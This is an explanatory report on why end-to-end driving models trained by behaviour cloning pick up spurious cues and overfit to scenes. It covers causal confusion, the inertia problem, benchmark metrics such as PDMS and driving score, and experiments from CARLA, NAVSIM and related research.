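# Why Driving Models Learn Spurious Correlations and Overfit to Scenes, and What Dataset Curation Changes

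## How driving models are trained and tested

Behaviour cloning trains a neural network to drive by copying recorded driving. An expert, either a human or a computer program, drives a car while software records the sensor readings and the expert's actions. Supervised learning then adjusts the network until it outputs roughly the expert's action from the same readings. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) traces the method to work by Widrow and Smith in 1964. Sensors and networks have advanced greatly since then, but *Diffusion-2BC* (2026) describes the method's supervised core as unchanged.

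Training on recorded driving is appealing because ordinary cars can produce huge quantities of records, nobody has to write a rule for every situation, and the network learns without causing crashes. But a record contains the expert's action and not the reason for it. If the car brakes while a pedestrian, a red light and a queue of traffic are all in view, the record does not show which of them mattered. A network can therefore fit the data closely and still drive badly. This report is about which of these failures come from the data, and which of those dataset curation can remove. Curation here means choosing, filtering, weighting, splitting, adding or re-recording training data.

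### Learning from an expert's record

Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, write the dataset as a list of $N$ records $\langle o_i, c_i, a_i \rangle$. The observation $o_i$ is the sensor readings at one moment, in their case a single camera image and the car's speed. The action $a_i$ is the expert's control input. The navigation command $c_i$ is needed because whether to turn at a crossroads can't be determined from the image alone. Dosovitskiy, Ros and colleagues (2017), in *CARLA*, use four such commands: follow the lane, or go straight, left or right at the next intersection.

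Training searches for the network weights $\theta$ that make the total imitation error as small as possible:

$$\theta^* = \arg\min_\theta \sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell\big(\pi(o_i, c_i; \theta),\, a_i\big)$$

The policy $\pi$ is the function from inputs to action that the network computes. The loss $\ell$ grows as the network's action departs from the expert's. Codevilla and colleagues use the absolute difference, so if the expert's steering value was 0.10 and the network outputs 0.25, the sum increases by 0.15.

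The formula has no term for collisions, traffic law or reaching the destination. Training penalizes the network for running a red light only because the expert stopped there. In the simulated drives behind *End-to-end Driving via Conditional Imitation Learning* (2017), the human driver tried to avoid collisions but ignored traffic lights and stop signs, so a perfect copy would ignore them too. Dropping, duplicating or reweighting records during curation changes the sum in the formula, and therefore the behaviour that training rewards.

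Many simulator studies replace the human driver with a program that reads the true state of the simulated world. Codevilla and colleagues did this to get demonstrations free of crashes and broken rules. However, the program may react to something that the network's camera cannot show.

### What a model takes in and puts out

A conventional driving system uses separate components to find the lanes and other road users (perception), pick a path (planning), and move the steering wheel and pedals (control). An end-to-end model is a single network trained to turn sensor input into a planned path or a control command. The task in *NAVSIM* (2024), a benchmark paper, is typical. The model receives images from eight cameras and a cloud of distance measurements from lidar (laser scanners), with up to 1.5 seconds of history. It also receives the car's ego status, which generally covers speed, acceleration,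 turning rate and navigation command. It outputs a trajectory, a series of positions and headings for the next four seconds, which ordinary control software converts into steering and acceleration. Other end-to-end models output steering, throttle and brake values directly.

A privileged planner receives the true positions of surrounding objects from the simulator or a dataset's annotations instead of using cameras. Some privileged planners are neural networks and others are hand-written programs. *Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) tests one of each: PlanT 2.0, which learns from demonstrations, and a version of PDM-Lite, a rule-based planner that can also serve as an expert. Comparing privileged planners with sensor-based models helps diagnose failures. When a camera-based model drives into a lorry, it may have failed to detect the lorry or may have detected it and planned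 badly. If a privileged planner hits the lorry, faulty detection is a much less likely explanation because the planner was given the lorry's exact position.

### Several different failures

A spurious correlation is a statistical link in the data between a cue and the expert's action where the cue does not cause the action. For example, an expert changes lane at roadworks because the lane ahead is blocked, but traffic cones usually stand nearby, so cones and lane changes occur together in the recordings. A shortcut is a model's decision rule that exploits such a link. The rule "if a cone is in view, change lane" works on data like the training data but fails when the cone stands harmlessly in the next lane, a situation that Gerstenecker and colleagues include in their tests. A dataset may contain many spurious correlations that a given network never uses.

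*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey spanning machine learning, classifies correlations by origin. Sampling-induced correlations come from how people collected the data. If every left turn in a dataset took place beside a petrol station, petrol stations would predict left turns, and a few more days of recording elsewhere would break the link. World-induced correlations also exist outside the dataset. Cones accompany blocked lanes on real roads, so a larger and perfectly representative sample would preserve the link. Curation can still weaken it, but only by making the data less like everyday driving, for example by staging or over-weighting the rare scenes in which cones block nothing.

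Causal confusion occurs when an imitating model mistakes a correlate or an effect of the expert's action for its cause. In the standard example, from de Haan and colleagues, a network brakes because a dashboard light is on, when the light comes on only because the driver has braked. Codevilla and colleagues describe a less artificial case, the inertia problem. A car waiting at a red light is nearly always still stopped in the next record, so low speed predicts not accelerating. A network that learns this rule tends to stay stopped after the light turns green.

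Scene overfitting means good performance that depends on places, layouts or scenarios from training and does not carry over to new ones. For example, a network might slow correctly at one junction because it has memorised the row of shops on the corner. This differs from the causal confusion in the dashboard-light example, since the shops are neither an effect of braking nor a sign that the driver has just braked. The network may drive flawlessly at that junction and show the defect only in another town, so researchers use a geographic split, in which no test location appears in the training data.

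Distribution shift is a difference between the situations in the training data and those the model meets in use. Snow, an unfamiliar city or the model's own driving can cause it. For example, a network might steer slightly wide and leave the car half a metre nearer the kerb than the expert ever drove. The training data contains no examples of recovering from that position, so the network's next output is likely to be worse, and the car drifts further. This can happen even on a familiar road and to a network that relies on the right cues.

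Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) quantify the worst case in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. A network that errs with probability $\epsilon$ in situations drawn from the expert's driving can make up to $T^2\epsilon$ expected mistakes over $T$ steps of its own driving. With an error rate of 0.001 and 100 steps, that is 10 expected mistakes, compared with 0.1 if the drift is ignored.

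These failures often occur together. de Haan and colleagues regard causal confusion as a harmful effect of distribution shift. The dashboard light and the need to brake coincide while the expert drives, but not once the network's own actions determine when the light comes on. The distinction still matters because different experiments expose each fault. Covering the light would expose a model that relies on it to brake. Testing in a new town would expose a model that has memorised its training scenes, and nudging the car off its lane centre, even on a familiar road, would expose a model that cannot correct its drift.

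### Open-loop and closed-loop tests

An open-loop test measures how far a model's planned path is from the path a human took in a recorded drive. The model plans a path from each recorded moment, but its plan doesn't affect the next input. Even if the planned path leads into a wall, the next image comes from the human's safe position on the road.

The usual measure is displacement error, or L2 error: the average straight-line distance between planned and recorded positions over $H$ future moments,

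$$\text{L2} = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{t=1}^{H} \lVert \hat{p}_t - p_t \rVert$$

where $\hat{p}_t$ is the planned position and $p_t$ the recorded one. A plan that misses by 0.2, 0.4, 0.8 and 1.4 metres at four successive half-seconds has an L2 error of 0.7 metres. Lower is better, with a caveat that *NAVSIM* makes central: several paths may be equally safe, and the measure penalises all of them except the one that the human happened to choose.

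In a closed-loop test, run in a simulator or on a road, the model's actions change its next input. If the car drifts, the next image shows the view from the drifted position. Testers can therefore check whether the model recovers from its own errors. The survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) lists this recovery among the things that log replay cannot show.

Simulators differ in how surrounding traffic behaves. *Towards learning-based planning* (Karnchanachari, Geromichalos et al., 2024) offers two settings. In one, other vehicles repeat their recorded movements whatever the model does, so a car behind may run into a model that brakes earlier than the human did. In the other, vehicles react according to a simple car-following rule, but pedestrians and cyclists still repeat their recorded movements. Closed-loop testing also takes far more computing time than open-loop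 testing, and rendered images never look quite like camera footage. These drawbacks explain why open-loop scores remain common.

### The datasets and benchmarks

**nuScenes** contains 1,000 scenes from Boston and Singapore, each 20 seconds long and recorded with six cameras, five radars and a lidar. Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues (2019) designed its tasks around detecting and tracking objects, and other researchers later used it for open-loop tests of planning.

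Karnchanachari and colleagues designed the **nuPlan** dataset for planning. It has 1,282 hours of human driving in Las Vegas, Boston, Pittsburgh and Singapore, with sensor data for 128 of them. Its closed-loop simulator supplies object positions and maps instead of rendering new camera images, so it suits privileged planners.

**NAVSIM** reuses nuPlan's real sensor data for a test between open and closed loop. The model plans once, and a simulator moves the car along the four-second plan while the traffic replays its recording. *NAVSIM* describes a filter that discards scenes a car could handle by simply holding its speed and heading, as well as scenes where the human's own path scores badly. About 103,000 samples remain for training (navtrain) and 12,000 for testing (navtest). The score, called PDMS, is

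$$\text{PDMS} = \text{NC} \times \text{DAC} \times \frac{5\,\text{EP} + 5\,\text{TTC} + 2\,\text{C}}{12}$$

NC measures whether the model avoids at-fault collisions, and DAC measures whether it stays on the drivable area. A zero on either makes the whole score zero. The remaining terms reward progress along the route (EP), a safe time margin before any collision (TTC) and comfort (C). Version 2 adds checks on traffic lights, driving direction and lane keeping. It also waives a penalty where the human driver broke the same rule, according to Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*. *Do Better Visual Representations Always Lead to Better End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (2026), for example, reports this extended score on navtest and on another test set, navhard.

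**CARLA** is an open-source urban driving simulator. Dosovitskiy and colleagues began with a small geographic split of two towns, using Town 1 for training and Town 2, which has different streets, for testing. Later releases added more towns, including Town 12 and Town 13, which are much larger than the early ones.

*Bench2Drive* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2024) is a closed-loop benchmark in CARLA that tests models on 220 routes of about 150 metres, each containing one of 44 scenarios, such as a vehicle cutting in or a parked car blocking the lane. Its official training data consists of about two million frames from a program that learned to drive by trial and error. The paper reports 10,000 clips, and the project page now lists 13,638. The test routes lie in towns that also appear in the training data, so *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets* (2024) classes Bench2Drive as a "training"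 benchmark. Gerstenecker and colleagues add that when the test also reuses the training scenarios, a model could score well through memorisation alone.

### Driving score and success rate

CARLA's driving score is the percentage of a route that the model completes, multiplied by a penalty for each infraction. In the version that Jia and colleagues list, hitting a pedestrian multiplies the score by 0.50, hitting a vehicle by 0.60 and running a red light by 0.70. A model that completes 90% of a route scores 90 with no infractions, 63 if it runs one red light and 44.1 if it runs two. The benchmark reports the average over all routes.

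Success rate is stricter than driving score. On Bench2Drive, it is the share of routes that the model finishes in time with no infractions. A model that completed every route but ran one red light on each would have a driving score of 70 and a success rate of zero. The term has a looser meaning in older CARLA results. Codevilla and colleagues point out that the original benchmark counted any arrival at the goal as a success, even if the car hit something on the way. Their own benchmark, NoCrash, ends the attempt and counts it as a failure at the first collision above a set force.

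Benchmarks also differ in how they treat slow driving. CARLA's own rules multiply the driving score by 0.70 for it. Bench2Drive leaves this penalty out and reports speed relative to nearby traffic as a separate "efficiency" figure (*Closed-Loop Aware Planning via Imitation-Free Speed Scoring for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, 2026). It also allows more time per route. Wang and colleagues report that one end-to-end model, Hydra-NeXt, scores 65.89 under the CARLA protocol and 73.86 under Bench2Drive's. An eight-point gap between two papers may therefore be due entirely to the choice of protocol.

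## Why minimising imitation error favours spurious cues

Behaviour cloning scores a network only on how closely its actions match the expert's, so two rules that produce the same actions on the recorded data get the same score, even if one would drive safely and the other would stop at the first red light and never move again. Such pairs are common in driving data because much of what a car's sensors register at any moment depends on what the driver did a moment earlier.

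### The causal graph of imitation

de Haan and colleagues draw this dependence as a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effect. The state at time $t$ is a list of variables, $X^t = [X^t_1, \dots, X^t_n]$. One might record whether a pedestrian is in the road, and another whether a light on the dashboard is lit. Arrows run from some of these variables to the expert's action $A^t$, and these variables are its causes. The expert ignores the rest, which the paper calls nuisance variables. The learner has no list of which are which.

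The previous state and action, $Z^t = [X^{t-1}, A^{t-1}]$, also influence every variable in the present state. The past is therefore a confounder, a common cause that makes its effects vary together. For example, a pedestrian in the road a tenth of a second ago made the expert brake, which lit the brake light. The pedestrian is still there, so the expert brakes again. The light and the braking coincide, although the light does not cause the expert to brake.

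In the paper's thought experiment, two networks with the same architecture learn from the same drives. Model A receives an image of the windscreen and the dashboard, including the brake light. Model B receives the same image with the dashboard masked. Both reach a low training error, but only B drives well on the road. The extra information makes A drive worse, which de Haan and colleagues treat as the telltale sign of causal confusion.

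Suppose, for example, that a pedestrian blocks the road five times in 1,000 frames, for 20 frames each time, and that the light in each frame shows whether the expert was braking in the previous frame.

| What the frame shows | Frames | Expert's action |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian, light off | 5 | brake |
| Pedestrian, light on | 95 | brake |
| No pedestrian, light on | 5 | do not brake |
| No pedestrian, light off | 895 | do not brake |

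The rule "brake if the light is on" matches the expert in 990 frames out of 1,000. Its ten errors fall at the start and end of each stop. On the road, the errors at the start prevent the car from stopping. The light is off when the pedestrian steps out, so the network does not brake, and the light stays off. If anything does trigger the brake, the rule fails in the opposite way by keeping it on. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) describes this latching as a common observation in self-driving research.

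A network that always recognised pedestrians would match the expert in all 1,000 frames by following the rule "brake if there is a pedestrian". But pedestrians are harder to recognise than a lit brake light. If the network misjudges whether a pedestrian is present in 2% of frames, this rule produces 20 errors, compared with 10 for the brake-light rule.

### Seeing and doing

Two probabilities capture the difference between these rules. $p(A \mid X)$ is how often the expert takes action $A$ in recorded moments when the state is $X$, and $p(A \mid do(X))$ is how often the expert would take it if someone intervened to set the state to $X$. Zeng, Cai and colleagues (2023) call these "seeing" and "doing" in *A Survey on Causal Reinforcement Learning*.

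In the invented data, the light is on in 100 frames and the expert brakes in 95 of them, so $p(\text{brake} \mid \text{light on}) = 0.95$. If an engineer disconnected the light from the brake pedal and switched it on in random frames, the expert would ignore it and brake only for pedestrians, who are present in 100 of the 1,000 frames. Then $p(\text{brake} \mid do(\text{light on})) = 0.10$. In the causal graph, this intervention deletes every arrow into the light.

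Behaviour cloning estimates the first probability, but safe driving needs the second. Once the network is in control, the link between the light and pedestrians breaks, but the right response to a pedestrian stays the same. de Haan and colleagues model any such shift in the state as an intervention on it. They prove, under mild assumptions, that a learner that matches the expert under all such interventions must have the correct causal graph. Intervening on the state variables removes all the arrows leading into them, so the only variables still related to the action are those with a direct arrow to it. A learner that agrees with the expert on which variables those are therefore has the same graph.

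### Is the past really a confounder?

Spencer and colleagues reject part of this account. Zeng and colleagues define a confounder in a causal graph as an unobserved common cause, but the previous state and action are recorded. When the learner observes every relevant variable, "seeing" and "doing" give the same answer. With unlimited data covering every state, behaviour cloning would then recover the expert's rule. The table above supports their argument. Each row specifies both the pedestrian and the light, and shows the expert's true response. The gap between 0.95 and 0.10 appears only for a learner that uses only the light.

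On their view the real culprits are limited data and networks that cannot reproduce the expert's rule exactly. The remaining errors then gather around cues that predict the expert well but feed the network's mistakes back to it. Spencer and colleagues distinguish three levels of difficulty:

- **Easy.** The network can represent the expert's rule exactly, and collecting enough data solves the problem.
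- **Goldilocks.** The network cannot match the expert exactly, but the expert at least occasionally visits every state that the network will reach. If the network visits no state more than $C$ times as often as the expert does, expected errors over $T$ steps grow no faster than $TC\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is the error rate on the expert's data.
- **Hard.** The network cannot match the expert and also reaches states that the expert never visits. Errors can then grow as $T^2\epsilon$, the worst case described in the previous section.

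With the previous section's 100 steps and error rate of 0.001, a $C$ of 5 lowers the bound from 10 expected errors to 0.5, if each wrong action counts as at most one error.

Spencer and colleagues seem right about the statistics, but "unlimited data covering every state" is a strong assumption. Only the ten frames in which the light and the pedestrian indicate different actions would correct the brake-light rule, and a competent expert produces few such frames. Both sides agree that cloning can fail even with infinite data if the expert reacts to something the record omits, as a simulator's rule-based driver may.

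### A red light in numbers

A dashboard light is easy to mask, but the car's own lack of motion is harder to remove as a cue. Suppose a car waits 30 seconds at a red light while a recorder stores 10 frames a second. The expert's action is "stay" in the first 299 of the 300 frames and "accelerate" in the last, when the light turns green. The rule "if stopped, stay stopped" matches the expert in 99.7% of the frames, yet a car that follows it never drives off.

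Recording ten such stops instead of one gives 3,000 frames and ten errors, so the bad rule is still right 99.7% of the time. The extra recordings do contain more examples of lights turning green, which may help a network learn to recognise them.

Wen, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Keyframe-Focused Visual Imitation Learning*, show the same pattern in a recording from the CARLA simulator and derive a rough condition for when it will cause trouble. Let $\epsilon_{CP}$ be the share of "changepoint" frames, where the expert's past actions do not predict the present one. If each changepoint costs an error of 1, a policy that merely continues past behaviour has an average error of $\epsilon_{CP}$. Let $\theta^{R*}$ be the network weights that would drive best, and $\text{MSE}_D(\theta^{R*})$ their average squared error on the expert's data. Training prefers the copying policy to the best driver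 whenever

$$\text{MSE}_D(\theta^{R*}) > \epsilon_{CP}$$

The left side is rarely zero, because demonstrations are noisy and training is imperfect. At the red light, $\epsilon_{CP}$ is 1/300, or 0.33%, so a network that uses the traffic light but errs in 0.5% of frames has a higher imitation error than one that ignores the light and copies. Curation can raise the right side. If training counts the green-light frame 30 times, the copying rule's error rises to 30/329, or about 9%. Wen and colleagues concede that the argument is not fully rigorous, because other weights might produce good driving and also fit the data better than copying.

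Even if past actions are deleted from the input, a network that receives several successive images can infer what the car was just doing and still rely on it. Wen and colleagues credit this observation to *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020), the paper that named the copycat problem.

### Why the easier cue tends to win

Often several rules fit the data about equally well, so accuracy alone doesn't determine which one a network learns. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In training, stars always appear at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right, so shape, size and position all distinguish them. A standard fully connected network learns position, and its accuracy drops to chance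 when the shapes change position. A convolutional network, which applies the same filters all over the image, could not use this shortcut. Which cue is easy to learn therefore depends on the network as well as the data.

In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguish a cue's predictivity, which is how reliably it indicates the right answer, from its availability, which is how easily a network can extract it. They generated artificial data with a "core" cue that was right 90% of the time and a less reliable "shortcut" cue, then made the shortcut more available by amplifying its signal. They measured each network's bias as its reliance on the shortcut minus that of a statistically optimal classifier. With enough amplification, networks relied more on the shortcut than on the core cue. The bias grew with depth and was larger in networks with nonlinear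 units than in purely linear ones.

The same thing happened with images. When the core cue was the colour of a square and the shortcut was the colour of a larger circle, a standard network favoured the circle even when its colour was less predictive. This preference for larger features is a problem for learning from traffic lights. *Resolving Copycat Problems in Visual Imitation Learning via Residual Action Prediction* (2022) points out that a light occupies only a few pixels, so an imitator struggles to detect the change from red to green. The car's speed, by contrast, is often given to the network directly as a number.

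How many training examples share a cue matters too. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, analyse this with the neural tangent kernel, an approximation that splits the training of a very wide network into separate patterns, each learned at its own speed. The error on pattern $i$ after training time $t$ shrinks as

$$e^{-\eta \lambda_i t}$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\lambda_i$ is larger for patterns that many examples share. If one pattern's $\lambda$ is ten times another's, then by the time the first error has fallen to 1% of its starting value, the second is still at 63%.

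Longer training need not close the gap. For a linear network and well-separated groups of examples, Lim and colleagues find that the final weight on the pattern belonging to group $k$ has the size

$$|w_k| = \frac{\pi_k \lVert\mu_k\rVert}{s + \pi_k \lVert\mu_k\rVert^2}$$

where $\pi_k$ is the group's share of the data, $\mu_k$ is its centre and $s$ is the average scatter within groups. Take two groups with 90% and 10% of the data, centres of length 1 and a scatter of 0.5. The majority's pattern gets a weight of 0.64 and the minority's gets 0.17. With no scatter at all, both weights would be 1. These are the weights of the best possible linear fit, so the imbalance comes from minimising average error on lopsided data and would survive a perfect training algorithm. This also explains why Hermann and colleagues could find linear networks nearly unbiased: they measured the departure from an optimal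 classifier, and here the optimum itself leans towards the majority.

*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* notes that large networks may also memorise the examples that contradict a shortcut instead of learning the relevant cue. A driving network could memorise the one frame in 300 where the car pulls away, perhaps by recognising the shopfronts in view. It would then reach zero training error without learning anything about green lights. None of these experiments on cue preference involved driving, but driving data has the same features: an easy cue, a hard cue, and a majority of frames in which the easy cue is enough.

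### Why held-out drives do not reveal the fault

Testing a network on data kept out of training, the usual safeguard in machine learning, catches ordinary overfitting, where the network has memorised its examples. It misses shortcuts when the training and test data come from a random split of one collection, because both sets then contain the same correlations. A red light in the test set, recorded by the same fleet of cars, will also have about 299 frames of waiting and one of pulling away, so the rule "if stopped, stay stopped" will still be right 99.7% of the time.

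Dagaev, Roads and colleagues (2021), in *A Too-Good-to-be-True Prior to Reduce Shortcut Reliance*, measured how far such a test can overstate a network's ability. They trained a deep network to recognise handwritten digits whose colours revealed the answer. Its accuracy was 0.999 on new digits coloured in the same way, but 0.384 on ordinary digits. They also suggest treating a high score from a very simple network as a warning sign. Such a network scored within 0.029 of the deep one on the coloured digits, which hints that the test could be passed using a shortcut.

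In imitation learning, the version of a model with the highest held-out accuracy may not be the one that performs best. *Object-Aware Regularization for Addressing Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2021) followed a network as it learned the video game Pong from images that displayed the expert's previous action. The network's accuracy on held-out expert play did not track its score when it played the game itself.

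### What can separate a cause from a correlate

Statistical analysis of the recordings alone can fail to identify the causes of the expert's actions. A standard approach tests whether a variable adds information about the expert's action once the past is known. De Haan and colleagues tried this on MountainCar, a simple simulated control task, with the previous action added to the state as a nuisance variable. Before accounting for the past, the nuisance variable shared 0.654 bits of information with the expert's action, more than one of the two real causes (0.377 bits) but less than the other (0.707 bits). Once the analysis took the past into account, all three fell below 0.03 bits, which would imply that none of them was a cause.

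The method fails because the present state of such a system is almost entirely determined by its past, so present variables add no information. This violates the faithfulness assumption, which holds that variables are independent only where the causal graph implies it. Much of driving is just as predictable from one frame to the next.

Intervening works better. In the brake-light case, an engineer could switch the light on and off and watch whether the expert reacts. A more practical version, called DAgger, lets the network drive and asks the expert what to do in the situations that result. If the network that relies on the brake light fails to slow for a pedestrian, the expert labels every frame of the approach "brake", and the light is off in each one. The table above had only five such frames, and one bad approach could add dozens. Spencer and colleagues explain that, in theory, DAgger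 makes expected errors grow in proportion to $T$ instead of $T^2$, provided that a single wrong action has limited consequences. They object that people find it hard to supply the right control inputs for a car they are not controlling, and that in many settings no expert is available to ask.

The remaining option is to collect or construct data in which the correlation varies. If some recorded cars have broken brake lights, the light stops being a dependable cue. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020) makes explicit that this strategy requires something to stay constant between the training and test conditions, because otherwise nothing the model could learn would carry over. *Invariant Learning via Probability of Sufficient and Necessary Causes* (2023) sets out a common assumption, that the link from the true cause to the right answer is the same everywhere.

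Training on several domains may not be enough to rule out a spurious cue. *Domain Generalization using Causal Matching* (2020) gives an example in which a rule that uses the wrong feature is 100% accurate in two different training domains and fails in a third. A driving equivalent might be a network that pulls away when the cross traffic stops, which could work in two cities with different streets and weather, then fail in a third where all the lights stay red for several seconds between phases. Adding cities helps only if the relationship between the cue and the correct action differs among them.

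Researchers can also create the variation themselves. In *Exposing the Copycat Problem of Imitation-based Planner*, Zhou, Shi and Li (2025) took real recordings from the Waymo Open Dataset and gave the same one-second history several different destinations. They searched the lane map for destinations the car could reach by going straight, turning or changing lane, at about the same distance as the original goal. A planner that only extrapolates the car's past motion can suit at most some of them. No human drove to the invented destinations, so there is no expert action to copy in training. Zhou and colleagues therefore combined imitation with reinforcement learning, which rewards a planner for making progress and avoiding collisions rather than for matching a recorded drive.

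### Searching over candidate causal graphs

de Haan and colleagues turned the idea of intervention into an algorithm. They write each candidate graph as a string $G$ of $n$ ones and zeros, with a one for every state variable that the graph treats as a cause. Three variables give eight candidates. Thirty give more than a billion, far too many to train a network for each, so a single network $f_\phi$ covers them all:

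$$\pi_G(X) = f_\phi([X \odot G,\; G])$$

The product $X \odot G$ sets to zero every variable that the graph leaves out. The network also receives $G$, so it can distinguish an omitted variable from one whose value is zero. During training, the algorithm draws graphs at random, and the network learns to imitate the expert from any subset of the variables.

The next step is to search for the right subset of variables, in one of two ways. In policy execution, the algorithm picks a graph, runs the corresponding policy for a whole episode and records the total reward. A linear regression on these results gives each variable a weight that shows whether using it tends to help, and the algorithm then favours graphs whose variables have high weights. Thirty variables need only 30 weights and a constant, which is why tens of episodes were enough in the simpler tasks. In expert-query mode, the algorithm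 finds the states where the candidate policies disagree most and asks the expert what to do in them. In the brake light example, the most useful question would be what to do when a pedestrian is present and the light is off.

The approach recovered much of the lost performance in small control tasks and a few video games, but camera images are a serious obstacle because a single pixel does not correspond to a cause or a nuisance. de Haan and colleagues therefore trained a second network to compress each image into 30 or 50 numbers, hoping each would represent one factor in the scene. If one number mixes the pedestrian with the brake light, no choice of $G$ can keep the pedestrian and drop the brake light. In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved that no method can separate such factors without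 supervision unless it builds in assumptions about the model and the data.

De Haan's method did poorly in later tests. *Object-Aware Regularization* compared methods on 27 Atari games with the previous action drawn into the image. Without any interaction with the environment, de Haan's method reached a median of 36.2% of human performance, against 44.1% for plain behaviour cloning. That comparison omits the intervention step, on which the method depends, but the same paper reports that restoring it improved the results only slightly. Wen and colleagues tried to include the method in their image-based tests and found that it did not scale to them. The intervention step would also be dangerous on real cars, because it runs candidate policies to measure their reward, and some of those policies ignore pedestrians.

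### When a spurious cue does no harm

De Haan and colleagues accept that a learner does not need to distinguish causes from correlates to perform well when training and use follow the same distribution. *On Covariate Shift of Latent Confounders in Imitation and Reinforcement Learning* (2021) shows this effect in a simulated recommendation system, where the expert had used information hidden from the imitator. Imitation reached the optimal score when there was no shift between training and use, but performance fell steadily as the shift grew.

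Using a correlated cue can be the best policy. Hermann and colleagues point out that when two cues are correlated, an optimal classifier relies to some degree on the less predictive one, so they count only the excess reliance as bias. Similarly, a human driver in fog slows when the brake lights ahead come on, without seeing the hazard itself. Removing every suspicious input can therefore hurt performance. The car's own speed is the cue behind the inertia problem, but when Wen and colleagues withheld it from a network that sees one image at a time, the success rate on a dense-traffic CARLA benchmark fell from 42.7% to 9.2%.

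The harm from relying on a correlation therefore depends on whether it still holds once the network is driving. The link between the brake light and the pedestrian does not, but the link between cones and blocked lanes mostly does, so a network that uses the cones will fail only at the occasional site where they block nothing.

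## Training experiments that add or remove an input

Researchers can run real versions of the brake-light thought experiment. They train the same network twice on the same recordings, once with a suspect input and once without, and then let both versions act. If the version with the extra input does worse, and the gap is larger than the ordinary variation between training runs, that input is causing the failure. Almost all of these experiments took place in games and simulators, in situations the experimenters chose, so they cannot show how often the same failure occurs on real roads. Most also date from 2019 to 2023, and newer models have since replaced the networks they tested.

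### Revealing the expert's previous action

De Haan and colleagues began with tasks much simpler than city driving: MountainCar, a simulated one-legged robot called Hopper, and the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. They trained two versions of each network with the same architecture and demonstrations. One version also received the expert's previous action, which was added to the state in MountainCar and Hopper and drawn on the screen as a small digit in the Atari games. The other version received random noise in place of the action in MountainCar and Hopper, and the original images in the Atari games.

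Networks trained with and without the previous action as an input both matched held-out expert play almost perfectly. The scores of networks without it approached the expert's as the number of demonstrations grew, while networks with it needed many more demonstrations to reach the same score, or never reached it. In Pong, the network that could see the previous action, shown as a digit, predicted the expert's held-out moves better than the network without it but played worse.

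De Haan and colleagues checked the explanation against the causal graphs their search found. In MountainCar and Hopper, the search kept the true causes and dropped the previous action. In Pong, they randomised the variables that the search had labelled as nuisances and turned the result back into images. The digit changed or became unreadable, while the ball and paddles stayed in place. The search was weaker when they mixed causes with nuisances by blending MountainCar's three numbers, and the reward after 20 questions to the expert fell from −140 to −165.

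A digit in the corner of a screen is an artificial nuisance. The car's own past positions are a more natural input, and Dequan Wang and colleagues tested them in *Monocular Plan View Networks for Autonomous Driving* (2019). They trained two networks to drive in the video game Grand Theft Auto V from an overhead view, one with the car's recent path and one without. De Haan and colleagues reproduce the results, without units:

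| Measure | With past positions | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Validation perplexity (lower is a better fit) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 144.92 | 268.95 |
| Interventions | 2.94 ± 1.79 | 1.30 ± 0.78 |
| Collisions | 6.49 ± 5.72 | 3.38 ± 2.55 |

The network with history predicted held-out expert driving better, yet it covered 46% less distance and needed more than twice as many interventions. The collision counts vary too much to be reliable evidence on their own. Ordinary overfitting does not explain the result, because it would have made the predictions of held-out driving worse. A shortage of recovery examples is also unlikely to explain it, because the training procedure perturbed the expert's driving.

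### More data and more standing still

Codevilla and colleagues looked for the same kind of failure in CARLA traffic, first by varying the amount of training data and then by changing what the network had to learn about its own speed. Their rule-based expert drove for more than 400 hours, and automatic filtering reduced the recordings to 100 hours. All the driving was in Town 1, which has 2.9 km of road. Even at an average of 10 km/h, 100 hours of driving would cover those roads about 345 times. The expert never overtook or changed lanes.

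In the NoCrash benchmark, the car drives 25 routes with no traffic, regular traffic and dense traffic. The tests cover Town 1 and the unfamiliar Town 2, in four kinds of weather from the training data and two new ones. Running a red light does not end a drive.

The researchers trained networks on 2, 10, 50 and 100 hours of driving, four times for each amount, using different random seeds. A seed sets the network's starting weights and the order in which it sees the examples. Ten hours gave the best results in most conditions, especially in dense traffic and unfamiliar surroundings. Failures from inertia, in which the car applied no throttle for at least eight seconds before time ran out, became more common as the amount of data grew.

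The table shows in more detail where the extra data hurt. It compares success rates, in per cent, after training on 10 and 100 hours of data.

| Test conditions | No traffic | Regular traffic | Dense traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training town, training weather | 97 → 96 | 83 → 87 | 43 → 42 |
| Training town, new weather | 99 → 99 | 77 → 80 | 47 → 38 |
| New town, training weather | 66 → 72 | 50 → 49 | 23 → 21 |
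| New town, new weather | 91 → 55 | 57 → 43 | 25 → 13 |

Most of the decline in performance is in the last row. In those conditions, the share of drives on empty streets that timed out rose from 4% to 42%, while collisions became rarer. The car was mostly standing still. But in the same town under familiar weather, timeouts on empty streets fell from 13% to 8%. Oddly, the 10-hour network did far better in the new town when the weather was also new. Codevilla and colleagues mention a similar anomaly on the original CARLA benchmark but do not explain it.

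The car's behaviour at traffic lights suggests scene overfitting as well as inertia. On the empty streets of the training town, the share of lights that the car crossed on red fell from 47% with 10 hours of data to 27% with 100. In the new town and weather, it rose from 64% to 78%. The extra data had taught the network to respond to lights mainly in the surroundings it was trained on. Codevilla and colleagues attribute this to a lack of variety, since extra hours add a lot of routine driving and few new reactions. They also noticed that the car reacted better to other vehicles when their model and colour were common in the training data.

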